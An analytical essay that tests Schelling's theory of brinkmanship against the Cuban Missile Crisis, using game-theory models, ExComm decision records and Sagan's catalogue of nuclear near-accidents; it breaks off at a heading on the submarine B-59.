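# The Cuban Missile Crisis as a Test of Schelling's Theory of Brinkmanship

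## Schelling's theory and the thirteen days

During the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, from 16 to 28 October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than at any other point in the Cold War. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy demanded that he remove them. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on the island but called it a "quarantine", because a blockade was an act of war under international law. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles.

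The crisis has become the standard example of brinkmanship, which means putting pressure on an opponent by raising a risk of war that both sides share. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), Adlai Stevenson coined the word in 1956 while running for president. He meant it as an insult to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had told *Life* magazine that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was a necessary art. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, developed the idea into a theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

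### A threat that nobody would choose to carry out

A nuclear power that threatens another with nuclear war unless it complies faces a credibility problem. According to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo in 1962, and the Soviet Union about 250. Despite this imbalance, 250 nuclear weapons are enough to ruin a country. If the Soviets had ignored such a threat, an American president would have had to choose deliberately between a diplomatic defeat and a catastrophe. Anyone who expected the president to act sanely could therefore have disregarded the threat. Making the threat more forcefully does not solve this problem, because the country that made it still won't want to carry it out once it has failed.

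One remedy is to give up the choice beforehand. A general who burns the bridge behind his own troops cannot retreat, and an attacker who sees it burning has to plan on a fight. American soldiers stationed in Europe served a similar purpose, since a Soviet attack would have involved them whether Washington liked it or not. Schelling argued that saying one *may* retaliate normally fails, because a government that says so admits that it still has a choice, and its opponent can guess what it will choose.

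Schelling's exception was a threat whose final step is not entirely anyone's decision. When a government sends troops, stops ships or puts its bombers on alert, war becomes a little more likely, because a false alarm, a panic, a misread signal or an officer who exceeds his orders could start one. The government can then truthfully say that war may or may not follow and that it is not sure itself. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. A war that starts this way is an inadvertent war, because neither government set out to start it. The threat is believable because the government making it doesn't have to want war, only to accept some chance of it, and everyone can see that it has. Schelling gives the everyday example of a rowing boat. A passenger who says "row, or I'll drown us both" gets no response, while one who starts rocking the boat is more convincing.

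*Arms and Influence* replaces the boat with two climbers roped together, each trying to make the other back away from a cliff. If the edge is sharp and the ground firm, a climber can stand right at the edge without frighten­ing anyone, because he would fall only if he jumped, and he will not jump. If there are loose pebbles and gusts of wind, each step towards the edge makes him more likely to slip and drag his partner down. In 1960 Schelling had described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, but irregularly, so that neither the climber nor an onlooker can tell exactly how great the risk is. A leader who uses risk as a tool therefore cannot control precisely how much of it he creates.

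Schelling also altered the rules of chess. Besides a win, a loss or a draw, a game can end in disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. In the first version, disaster follows at once when one player's queen and the other player's knight have both crossed the centre line. Careful players never let this happen. Whoever crosses first deters the other from crossing, because the other can see exactly which move would ruin them both.

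In the second version, the referee rolls a die when both pieces are across. A one brings disaster, and on any other number play continues, with another roll after each move while both pieces remain across. The second player now has a reason to cross, because he can expose both players to a one-in-six chance of disaster and wait to see who pulls back. The cumulative risk grows as they wait, and after four rolls it is slightly more than half. Making the penalty uncertain gives the players a way to put pressure on each other, whereas the certain penalty in the first version kept them both from crossing.

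### How much risk is enough

Underneath the climbers and the chess players is a game that theorists call Chicken, after the contest in which two teenagers drive at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. With 1 for getting one's way, −1 for giving way alone and −10 for the crash, it looks like this (A's result comes first in each pair):

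| | B gives way | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds out** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If either player is sure that the other will hold out, its best reply is to swerve, so each tries to convince the other that it will hold out. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, treated the missile crisis as a game of Chicken played in real time, which continues from day to day with a rising risk of catastrophe as long as both sides hold out. The payoffs above come from their model, in which the most a player can lose from war is 10, and they call the numbers guesses.

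The numbers are still good enough to show why the size of the risk matters. The reasoning comes from Schelling's chapter on randomised threats in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The opponent already has the prize, and he keeps it if he holds out and war doesn't come. If the risk of war is *r*, holding out is worth (1 − *r*) − 10*r*, which is 1 − 11*r*. Giving way is worth −1, so he gives way only if *r* is more than 2/11, about 18 per cent.

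The threatener's calculation is different because he does not know what kind of opponent he faces. Suppose there is an even chance that the opponent will not yield at any risk the threatener can create. If the opponent yields, the threatener gets 1. If not, the threatener has to give way unless war comes first, and his expected payoff is −1 − 9*r*. The threat is therefore worth −4.5*r* on average. Dropping the matter at the start is worth −1, so the threat is worth making only if *r* is below 2/9, about 22 per cent.

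The risk must therefore fall between 18 and 22 per cent. One roll of the chess referee's die carries a 17 per cent risk, which is just too low, and two rolls carry 31 per cent, which is too high. If the chance that the opponent is unyielding rises above 55 per cent, no risk is suitable. At 60 per cent, for example, the ceiling drops to about 15 per cent, which is below the floor, so any risk big enough to move an opponent who can be moved is more than the threatener should accept.

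These percentages are illustrative and should not be applied to 1962. If war is counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, both limits fall to about 2 per cent at even odds. The calculation also assumes that the share of unyielding opponents stays the same whatever the risk, which Schelling acknowledged was a special assumption. If people's breaking points vary smoothly, a bigger risk will make more of them yield.

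It also leaves out Schelling's further point that the threat carries risk even while it is working. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands the threat, let alone obeys it. Counting the risk during those seconds lowers the maximum risk the driver can accept.

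### Stopping an opponent and moving one

Making someone act is harder than stopping them from acting. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from compellence, a word he coined for a threat meant to make someone act, such as withdrawing missiles. To deter an enemy's advance, an army may only need to burn the bridge behind it and wait. To force the enemy to retreat, it has to set fire to the grass behind it, with the wind blowing towards the enemy, and then move forward.

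The difference affects how large a threat should be. A deterrent threat can be far larger than what it protects, because if it works it is never carried out. A compellent threat often has to start causing harm before anyone believes it, and it keeps harming both sides until the opponent complies, so making it too large is self-defeating. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. Once the box is started, nobody can switch it off until the opponent has met the demand. No sane government would start it if the chance of war on each spin were high enough, but a government might if the chance were small, and the opponent would then have good reason to comply quickly.

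Compellence also needs a deadline, or the opponent can delay indefinitely, and a believable promise that the pressure will stop once he complies. It also humiliates the opponent. A government deterred from attacking can claim that it never meant to attack, but Khrushchev could hardly claim that he had already planned to withdraw his missiles.

### From the photographs to the settlement

Kennedy turned to compellence after a warning had failed. The first Soviet shipments reached Cuba in late July 1962, according to Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014). In September, after Soviet officials had assured him that they would put no nuclear weapons there, Kennedy said publicly that the United States would not permit any. Schelling counted the American warnings as a deterrent threat that was either unclear or not believed. Slantchev thinks Kennedy was mainly reassuring the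 American public by forbidding something he did not expect Moscow to do. The timing supports Slantchev's view, since the Soviet operation was well under way by September. Either way, Kennedy had limited his own options. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers on 16 October (quoted in Bernstein).

Some of the missiles had a range of 1,100 miles and could reach Washington, and the others had a range of 2,200 miles and could reach most large American cities. Dixit and colleagues date the main events as follows.

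| October 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | An American U-2 spy plane photographs missile sites under construction in western Cuba. |
| 16 | Kennedy sees the evidence and convenes a group of senior advisers, later known as ExComm. |
| 18–20 | ExComm, which began by discussing air strikes and invasion, moves towards a blockade. A straw vote on the 20th goes 11 to 6 for it. |
| 22 | Kennedy reveals the missiles on television, demands their withdrawal and announces the blockade. He sets no deadline. |
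| 24 | The blockade takes effect. Soviet ships with the most sensitive cargo stop or turn back. |
| 26 | In a private letter, Khrushchev offers to withdraw the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba. |
| 27 | In a public letter, Khrushchev asks in addition for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. A Soviet missile brings down a U-2 over Cuba. American planners prepare an air strike for the 29th or 30th. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, gives the Soviet ambassador the American terms. |
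| 28 | Khrushchev announces that the Soviet Union will dismantle the missiles and ship them home. |

The Soviet Union publicly agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba under verification, and the United States agreed not to invade the island. The United States also secretly offered to remove its fifteen Jupiter missiles from Turkey after a few months, but the offer would lapse if the Soviets mentioned it openly. Only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of the trade, according to Bernstein, and it stayed secret for some 25 years. Arguments over inspection and Soviet bombers in Cuba continued after 28 October. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, according to the Miller Center's *JFK and the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

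### In what sense the crisis is a test

Schelling published his idea two years before the crisis, so he cannot have fitted it to Cuba. He drew it from earlier crises. *The Strategy of Conflict* discusses the American troop landing in Lebanon in 1958, the Chinese islands that Washington helped to defend, and Berlin. Arms Control Wonk fairly points out that Schelling observed and defined brinkmanship but did not invent it. The same article questions how much his ideas influenced official thinking, so it would be rash to assume Kennedy worked from the book.

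By 1966, though, Schelling was using Cuba as an illustration. When he described the blockade as leaving the Soviets the last chance to turn aside, he already knew that they had done so. He did not know about the Turkish deal, which his chapter mentions only in a footnote, as a widespread suspicion. The crisis is therefore a weaker test of his theory than a prediction made independently and then checked. It is still a test, because he had stated the mechanism beforehand without drawing on this case, and the record is now far fuller than the one he had.

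The outcome of the crisis is weak evidence for brinkmanship. The Soviet Union removed the missiles and there was no war, but that is equally consistent with an ordinary threat of a deliberate air strike or a plain trade. The peace also does not prove that the danger was small. Schelling remarked that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to decide that the game is safe. Each step of the mechanism therefore needs to be checked, using four questions about the blockade, the near-accidents at sea and in the air, and the bargaining of 26 to 28 October.

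1. **Did a deliberate step raise the risk of war?** A plane that strays off course may frighten both governments without being anyone's threat. The step has to be deliberate, but creating risk need not be its purpose. Schelling allowed that a government can get this kind of threat as a by-product of precautions it takes for other reasons.

2. **Was part of that risk outside the leaders' control?** If Kennedy could have halted the escalation whenever he liked, he was making an ordinary threat, with the ordinary credibility problem.

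3. **Did the other side see it?** A danger that came to light only decades later cannot have moved anyone in October 1962.

4. **Did the other side give way because of it?** This is the hardest to answer. Khrushchev may have seen the risk, and feared it, and still have withdrawn because he expected Kennedy to order an invasion or because the terms were good enough; historians still disagree about which it was. The question also applies to Kennedy, who gave up the missiles in Turkey under the same shared risk.

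## The blockade and the odds of war

Until the morning of 18 October, ExComm seriously discussed only three responses: an air strike on the missile sites, a wider strike that would also hit aircraft on the ground, and a full invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had raised the idea of a blockade at the end of the meeting on the 16th, but according to Dixit and colleagues, most members came to support it only between the 18th and the 20th.

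The blockade gained support largely because the air strike came to look worse. The civilians had imagined a quick raid on the missiles, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a massive attack. They thought a quick raid so dangerous and ineffective that they would rather have done nothing. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a strike without warning to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy backed him. The CIA also believed that some of the missiles were already operational, so the Soviets might fire any that survived a strike at American cities. A review in *The New York Review of Books* adds that nobody knew how many sites there were to hit, and that Moscow could retaliate in Berlin, where it had stronger forces. An invasion would take time to prepare, so President Kennedy could begin with a blockade and keep the invasion in reserve.

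The obvious objection to a blockade was that it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba and gave the crews there more time to finish their work. In a recorded exchange quoted in Times Higher Education's *Cold war crisis in Camelot*, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade would "lead right into war" and was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Senator William Fulbright called the blockade the worst of the alternatives.

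### Neither safe nor a path to war

LeMay saw the risk of war as a drawback of the blockade, whereas Schelling thought the blockade would have been pointless without that risk. In *Arms and Influence* he described the crisis as a contest in taking risks. Stopping ships would not have led directly to general war, because one government or the other would have had to take several more steps first. But if stopping ships had carried no risk, Khrushchev could have ignored the blockade and kept his missiles.

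Schelling wrote that the blockade directly threatened a minor naval clash with major diplomatic stakes. Once the American ships were in position, they only had to wait. Moscow had about forty-eight hours to decide whether its ships should seek a collision, and it could reach their captains by radio. The Navy could physically have moved out of the way, but the president's public announcement had made that politically almost impossible. Schelling thought Kennedy had been lucky to find a compellent threat with one of the main advantages of deterrence, which is that the other side has to make the next move.

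Schelling also asked why Kennedy did not stop Soviet ships outside Vladivostok instead, or close the Panama Canal to them. He answered that pressure near Cuba showed what the dispute was about and what would end it. Acting away from Cuba would have left Soviet leaders wondering what else the United States wanted, and might have set off a round of reprisals in other places.

This reading fits the ships at sea better than the missiles on land. In *One Minute to Midnight*, the journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) used Soviet and American records to plot the ships' positions. Khrushchev ordered sixteen missile-carrying ships to turn back on the morning of 23 October, a day before the blockade took effect. He let five others continue because they were only hours from a Cuban port. One of the five, the *Aleksandrovsk*, was carrying nuclear warheads. When Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, remarked on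 the 24th that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball", the missile ships were already heading home and were at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship.

The blockade thus deterred further shipments before it had begun. Khrushchev may have feared a war, or he may only have wanted to keep the US Navy from searching his missiles; the order is consistent with either motive. By that point, the blockade had made no visible progress toward compelling him to remove the missiles already in Cuba.

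### "A full retaliatory response"

In the speech announcing the blockade, Kennedy also made a threat that, as worded, left nothing to chance. In the transcript, *President Kennedy Announces the Cuban Naval Blockade*, he says that the United States will treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response". This was a deterrent threat against firing the missiles. Kennedy was less specific about what would happen if the Soviets kept them in Cuba, saying only that "further action will be justified" if the preparations continued.

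Taken literally, the retaliation sentence has the credibility problem that Schelling's theory starts from. Less than six months earlier, McNamara had set out a strategy of controlled and flexible response, and Schelling thought the new threat probably contradicted it. The strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter interpreted the threat to mean only that Kennedy would treat an attack on a neighbour like an attack on the United States, which left him free to choose a limited reply. Schelling answered that this was still a threat of nuclear war, and that a government would be more likely to carry it out on impulse than after reflection.

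He nevertheless found it "not entirely incredible". American officials would have taken the sentence as policy, so saying it must have made it somewhat more likely that one nuclear explosion would set off general war. Even if Kennedy had promised restraint, nobody could have been certain that his government would keep to it in the hours after a nuclear explosion. Kennedy worded the threat as a certainty, but much of its force came from the chance that Washington would retaliate without stopping to think. The threat also covered *any* missile, including one that a Soviet crew fired without orders, so it made general war depend partly on how well Moscow controlled its troops.

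### Buying time

By 20 October most of ExComm wanted to combine the blockade with an ultimatum of 48 to 72 hours and to use force when it expired. Kennedy announced the blockade without the ultimatum, so it lacked the deadline that compellence requires. He recognized the problem on the day of the speech, saying in a recording that Dixit and colleagues quote, "I don't think we're gonna be better off if they're just sitting there." Three days later McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, called a plateau the most dangerous thing.

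Kennedy left the deadline out anyway, which is good evidence that he wanted time for a settlement more than he wanted to frighten Khrushchev. Dobbs reports that when Kennedy heard on 24 October that Soviet ships were turning round, he immediately ordered the aircraft carrier *Essex* not to engage them and to give them time to turn. He would hardly have done this if he had wanted to get as much pressure as possible out of the danger at sea. Dobbs has since argued, in an article that Newser's *JFK's 'Eyeball-to-Eyeball' Standoff Is a Myth* summarises, that Kennedy was sceptical of "red lines" and willing to make concessions.

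In Schelling's theory, a risk can put pressure on an opponent even if it is only a by-product of an action taken for another reason. Kennedy could have sent out the fleet purely to gain time, and Khrushchev would still have had to consider what might happen if a destroyer captain and a submarine captain misunderstood each other. The threatener's motives matter only if they affect how much danger the opponent sees, or whether he believes it will last until he gives way.

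In practice motives do matter, because a leader who dislikes the danger will keep trying to reduce it, and his opponent may notice. Dixit and colleagues, drawing on Soviet records, suggest that Khrushchev increased his demands on 26 October partly because the Navy was enforcing the blockade so gently. That is some evidence for the theory, since he asked for more when the visible risk fell. Kennedy's caution may therefore have reduced the pressure that the blockade had created.

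### From one in a thousand to even

The most quoted estimate of the danger comes from *Kennedy* (1965), a biography by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's special counsel. According to Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the odds that the Soviets would "go all the way to war" had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". The phrase does not mention nuclear weapons, although Kennedy almost certainly had them in mind. Sorensen does not say when Kennedy made the remark, and he published it two years after Kennedy's death.

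Later writers have presented the figure in different ways. Graham Allison put it on the first page of *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of how the two governments reached their decisions, and Dixit and colleagues cite it from that book. They describe it as a later estimate than the 20 per cent Kennedy gave on the day the blockade began, which they cite from Dobbs's book. That order suggests that Kennedy saw the danger rise, but Sorensen's sentence gives no date for the estimate. By 2007 the *Harvard Gazette*, in *JFK and the Cuban missile crisis*, was attributing the same odds to historians "in hindsight", which makes a president's remembered impression sound like a research finding.

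There is some reason to treat the remark with caution. Bernstein accuses the memoirists who admired Kennedy of creating "often false history", and exaggerating the danger would make the escape from it more impressive. Sorensen's report may still be true, but no other evidence here confirms it.

The 20 per cent estimate has a different weakness. Kennedy's information could have made it too high or too low. On the morning of the 24th, ExComm was convinced that a clash with Soviet ships was imminent, but the missile ships had already been sailing home for a day. If Kennedy formed his estimate that morning, it rested partly on a confrontation that was not about to happen. He was also unaware of a real danger, because the Americans did not know that the four submarines Khrushchev had left near the blockade line carried nuclear torpedoes.

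Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young member of one of the crisis working groups. He and his immediate superiors put the probability of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They reasoned that the United States had such overwhelming nuclear superiority that Khrushchev, if he was at all rational, had to back down without getting much in return. Senior officials gave him far higher figures, which astounded him. He later decided the officials had been right, because he and the other junior staff had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

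Ellsberg's original reasoning is sound for the odds that somebody would *choose* war, which may well have been tiny. But it leaves out inadvertent war, and a threat that leaves something to chance depends on that risk. This omission may explain much of the gap between Ellsberg's figure and Kennedy's.

The peaceful outcome does little to settle who was right. Peace was 99.9 per cent likely if the chance of war was 1 in 1,000, and 50 per cent likely if the chance was even. Someone who began by thinking these two estimates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one. If the estimates were 1 per cent and 20 per cent, the same person should move only from 50–50 to about 55–45. Ten such crises without a war would be much more informative, since that would have only about an 11 per cent chance of happening if the risk were 20 per cent each time. Dean Acheson, a former secretary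 of state whom Kennedy consulted, said that "plain dumb luck" had prevented a nuclear explosion, according to Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?*, and the peaceful outcome cannot refute him. Ellsberg changed his mind because of evidence about how the crisis had worked, which is a much better guide to the odds of war than how it ended.

### Thirteen days of Chicken

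Dixit and colleagues built a model to work out what odds like Kennedy's would imply. It has thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October. Each day the two sides decide simultaneously whether to concede or hold out. If either concedes, the game ends with the payoffs of the earlier Chicken table, in which the gain from getting one's way (*W*) and the loss from giving way alone (*L*) are both 1. If neither side concedes, disaster strikes with a set probability that rises each day. If disaster doesn't strike, the game moves on to the next day.

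Neither side can change these probabilities, so the model treats all the danger as autonomous risk, the part of the risk of war that comes from being in a crisis at all and that neither leader can remove except by ending the crisis. Each leader decides how long to stay in the crisis, whereas in the earlier calculation of a workable range the decision was how much risk to create.

*C* is how much a side would lose in a disaster. Each side knows its own *C* but not its opponent's, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A side whose *C* is below 1 would rather have the disaster than back down, so one in ten possible opponents will never concede.

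Each side concedes on the first day that the harm it would suffer from a disaster exceeds a threshold, which falls from day to day. Until then, waiting is worth another day's risk because the other side may concede first, especially since the waiting side can still concede the next day. The sides that fear war most concede early, so those that remain are less and less willing to concede.

The last day is the easiest to calculate, because disaster is then certain if both hold out. Let *q* be the chance that the other side concedes. Conceding is worth −(1 − *q*)*L*, and holding out is worth *qW* − (1 − *q*)*C*. The two are equal when

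*C* = *L* + *Wq*/(1 − *q*).

If *W* and *L* are both 1 and *q* is 1/6, the threshold is 1 + (1/6)/(5/6), or 1.2. A leader who would lose 1.3 in a disaster should concede, and one who would lose 1.1 should hold out, even though disaster is certain if his opponent also holds out. He accepts this risk because disaster is only slightly worse for him than defeat, and he has a one-in-six chance of winning.

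The table gives the results for six of the days from the 2019 version of the paper by Dixit and colleagues, except for the last column, which is recalculated from their daily risks and thresholds.

| October | Daily risk put in | Threshold for *C* | Risk that day, if the crisis reaches it | Published running total | Recalculated running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
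| 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 7% | 19% | 13% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 13% | 30% | 15% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 30% | 46% | 16% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 46% | 53% | 16% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 71% | 58% | 16% |

Dixit and colleagues highlight two of these results. The risk of disaster on Saturday 27 October was nearly 50 per cent if the crisis was still unresolved that day, and the cumulative risk over the whole crisis was nearly 60 per cent.

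The Saturday figure follows from their assumption of a 75 per cent chance of disaster if neither side conceded. In their solution, each side concedes that day with a probability of 21 per cent, so both hold out with a probability of about 62 per cent. Multiplying that by 75 per cent gives a chance of disaster of about 46 per cent. Had they assumed a 1 per cent risk for Saturday, the top of Ellsberg's range, the figure could not have exceeded 1 per cent.

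Dixit and colleagues guessed the daily risks, as they did the payoffs, and chose them partly to match Kennedy's estimates, so the model's output cannot confirm that he was right. The model may also misrepresent his view. He spoke of the risk of war, while the model uses the risk of nuclear catastrophe. His 20 per cent was most naturally a forecast for the whole crisis, but the model uses it as the risk for one Wednesday and adds larger risks for the following days. Dixit and colleagues also assume that disaster would have been certain on the 28th because American invasion plans would have gone into effect, yet the planned air strike was a day or two away and Kennedy had not ordered it.

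The 58 per cent figure also does not follow from the model. Disaster can happen on a given day only if the crisis lasts that long, and in the model it usually doesn't. The crisis reaches Saturday only if both sides have a *C* below 1.80 (a probability of 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3 per cent) and have escaped disaster on all eleven earlier days (16 per cent). The combined probability is about half of one per cent, so Saturday's high risk adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the total. Summed over all thirteen days, the chance of disaster is about 16 per cent. Ignoring every concession made more than a day earlier reproduces the published column, so Dixit and colleagues seem to have kept counting crises that had already ended.

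The lower total is the risk as it would have looked on 16 October, when either side might still have turned out to be timid. But by the 27th both governments had held out for eleven days, and for that case the model still gives a risk of 46 per cent, if one accepts the 75 per cent used to calculate it.

Dixit and colleagues infer from the length of the crisis that both governments were hard-line. Even if the Soviet leadership had privately decided to give way by 22 October, as some evidence suggests, its *C* would have been only about 4.3 on a scale that runs to 10. Another explanation they offer is that both sides underestimated the danger until the near-collisions of the last two days. A government will hold out if it does not much fear war or if it has not noticed how close war is. The model does not distinguish between these cases, so it cannot show whether Moscow saw the risk.

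## Incidents that the leaders did not control

The model that Dixit and colleagues built has two players, one for each government. *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999) tests that simplification by asking the reader to imagine watching chess on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. Most people would assume that each side has one player with a plan. After several games, an observer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is moving the pieces, each by its own routine, or that several people share one side and bargain over every move.

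Graham Allison set out these three models in the book's first edition in 1971. In the rational actor model, a government behaves like one person choosing the best means to an end. In the organisational behaviour model, its actions result from large organisations following their standard procedures. In the governmental politics model, they result from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power. The models explain the blockade, respectively, as a sensible middle course, an operation for which the Navy already had a plan, and the option that ExComm could agree on.

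### Routines on both sides

The Soviet missile sites are the book's best example of routine. The crews built them as they did at home, with four launchers to a site and the usual spacing. American analysts recognised the pattern from photographs of Soviet bases and from a manual that a spy had supplied. The crews had never camouflaged construction work in the Soviet Union, and they did little to camouflage the Cuban sites until Kennedy revealed them, although the operation depended on secrecy.

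Habit was one reason the Soviet troops did little to hide the missile sites. General Anatoli Gribkov, whom the Soviet General Staff sent to inspect the work, said that Cuba's sparse woods could not hide a missile base from the air. But the troops put up camouflage nets within days of Kennedy's speech, so they could have done more earlier. Allison and Zelikow conclude that the commanders had orders both to hide the work and to finish it by early November, and that they put finishing first.

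Khrushchev sent the anti-aircraft missiles first, apparently to stop American U-2s from photographing the rest of the deployment. Yet the crews had standing orders to fire only if attacked, and they let flights pass on 14, 15 and 17 October. On the 27th, when Khrushchev no longer wanted them to fire, they shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission.

Allison and Zelikow reproduce an account of a quarrel in the Pentagon on the evening of 24 October. McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, why two destroyers were so far from the blockade line, and learned that they were holding down a Soviet submarine. Anderson said the blockade was going according to plan. When McNamara asked which plan, Anderson handed him a black notebook that set it out, and McNamara pushed it away.

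Later evidence has undermined part of the claim that the Navy would not listen. Dixit and colleagues, citing the 1971 edition, write that the political leaders wanted the ring of ships closer to Cuba, but that the Navy mostly kept to its standard procedures. The second edition, which uses Kennedy's secret recordings, contradicts this. McNamara suggested intercepting ships about 800 miles from Cuba, beyond the range of Soviet bombers there. On the night of October 23, the British ambassador proposed 500 miles, to give the Russians more time. Kennedy agreed over McNamara's objections, and the line moved. The Navy also held its fire when the White House told it to, even when a Swedish ship ignored its requests to stop.

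The second edition makes an error of its own when it describes the *Kimovsk*, which was carrying missiles, as turning round just before the Navy was due to intercept it on 24 October. According to Dobbs, the missile ships had turned back the day before, so the famous near-collision did not take place.

Allison thought that this kind of muddle meant game theory could not explain the crisis. Dixit and colleagues accept most of his evidence but conclude that game theory can explain it. They treat each government as a coalition of players with different aims and information, of whom Kennedy and Khrushchev were only the most senior. They argue that the muddle makes the threat credible, because a president whose orders may be distorted before they reach a destroyer can truthfully say that the blockade might lead to war.

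This explains why such a threat is believable, but not how a leader could use it safely. Dixit and colleagues call brinkmanship a "deliberate and controlled loss of control". The leader sets the probability of disaster but cannot decide whether it happens. Kennedy had only limited control over that probability. On 24 October, he learned that McNamara had just set up a new procedure for signalling Soviet submarines to surface by dropping small depth charges on them. Kennedy said he didn't want a submarine to be the first thing the Navy attacked. McNamara answered that restricting the commanders could lead to the loss of an American ship, and Kennedy let the plan proceed. A civilian had devised this procedure, so the danger at sea did not come only from old naval habits.

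### What Sagan found in the archives

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified records to test two theories about accidents. High reliability theory holds that a well-designed organisation can prevent serious accidents by training its people and keeping backups for whatever may fail. The theory's supporters point to American aircraft carriers, according to a review of the book. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw and are so tightly linked that one failure sets off another before anyone can intervene.

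Nuclear forces should fit the first theory well, because military discipline is strict and nobody gains from an accident. Some of the record supports it. According to Allison and Zelikow, who use Sagan's figures, the American bomber and missile force increased its nuclear weapons on active alert from 1,433 to 2,952. Its B-52 bombers flew about 20 million miles during the crisis without a crash. The alert was partly a signal to Moscow, and so a deliberate increase in risk of the kind Schelling described. It also meant that ordinary mistakes happened around armed planes and missiles.

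Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots heard the klaxon signaling nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. They knew there would be no practice drills during the alert, so they believed war had begun.

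The intruder at Duluth was a bear. In Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), Sagan says that the pilots had started their engines when a commander checked with Duluth and drove onto the runway to stop them. According to a list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, drawn largely from Sagan's book, the planes were already moving down the runway.

The interceptors were there to destroy Soviet bombers, but there were none. A crash, or a pilot mistaking an American bomber for a Soviet one, was more likely than an attack on the Soviet Union. Each pilot flew alone, with nobody on board to object. Sagan himself says that reaching all-out nuclear war would have taken "many steps."

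At 4 a.m. on October 26, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas long-range missile on a test flight scheduled before the alert. Crews were putting nuclear warheads on the missiles around it. Leaders in Washington did not know about the launch, according to Sagan's account, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The Peace Foundation's list, which calls the missile a Titan, assumes that Soviet observers were watching the base. Arms Control Wonk points out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite, so the Soviets may not have seen the launch.

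The same day, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base rushed the first Minuteman missile into service. They had no guards to spare for storing the launch codes and equipment separately, so they left both in the silo, where one person could physically have launched the missile.

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Someone was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Overlapping radars that should have revealed the error were not operating. The office that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites was doing other work because of the crisis. The air defence command, NORAD, alerted all its forces. The alarm ended after 9:02 passed without an explosion.

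The false alarm at Volk Field can fairly be called a success for high reliability, because the commander checked before letting the planes go. The mistake at Moorestown was also caught, but it supports Sagan's case for normal accidents much better. The backups there had failed, and the alarm was judged false because nothing had exploded. The alert had also weakened the safeguards by pulling staff off routine work and hurrying new equipment into use.

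### Two spy planes

On the night of 26 October, a U-2 left Alaska for the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The pilot was navigating by the stars, but the northern lights interfered with his readings and he strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot him down, and he ran out of fuel before he could leave Soviet airspace. American fighters took off to escort him as he glided home. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which each pilot could have fired at his own discretion.

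This incident could have started a war if the fighters had met, or if Soviet commanders had taken the U-2 for a scout ahead of a bombing raid. Unlike the false alarms in Wisconsin and New Jersey, it was visible to both sides, and Khrushchev protested to Kennedy about it.

The second U-2 was flying over Cuba on the 27th when a Soviet missile brought it down, killing the pilot. According to Dixit and colleagues, a local commander had read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. The same day, Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, ordered his own gunners to fire on any American plane and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. Kennedy therefore faced what looked like a Soviet decision to escalate, although nobody in Moscow had made one.

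### The submarine B-59

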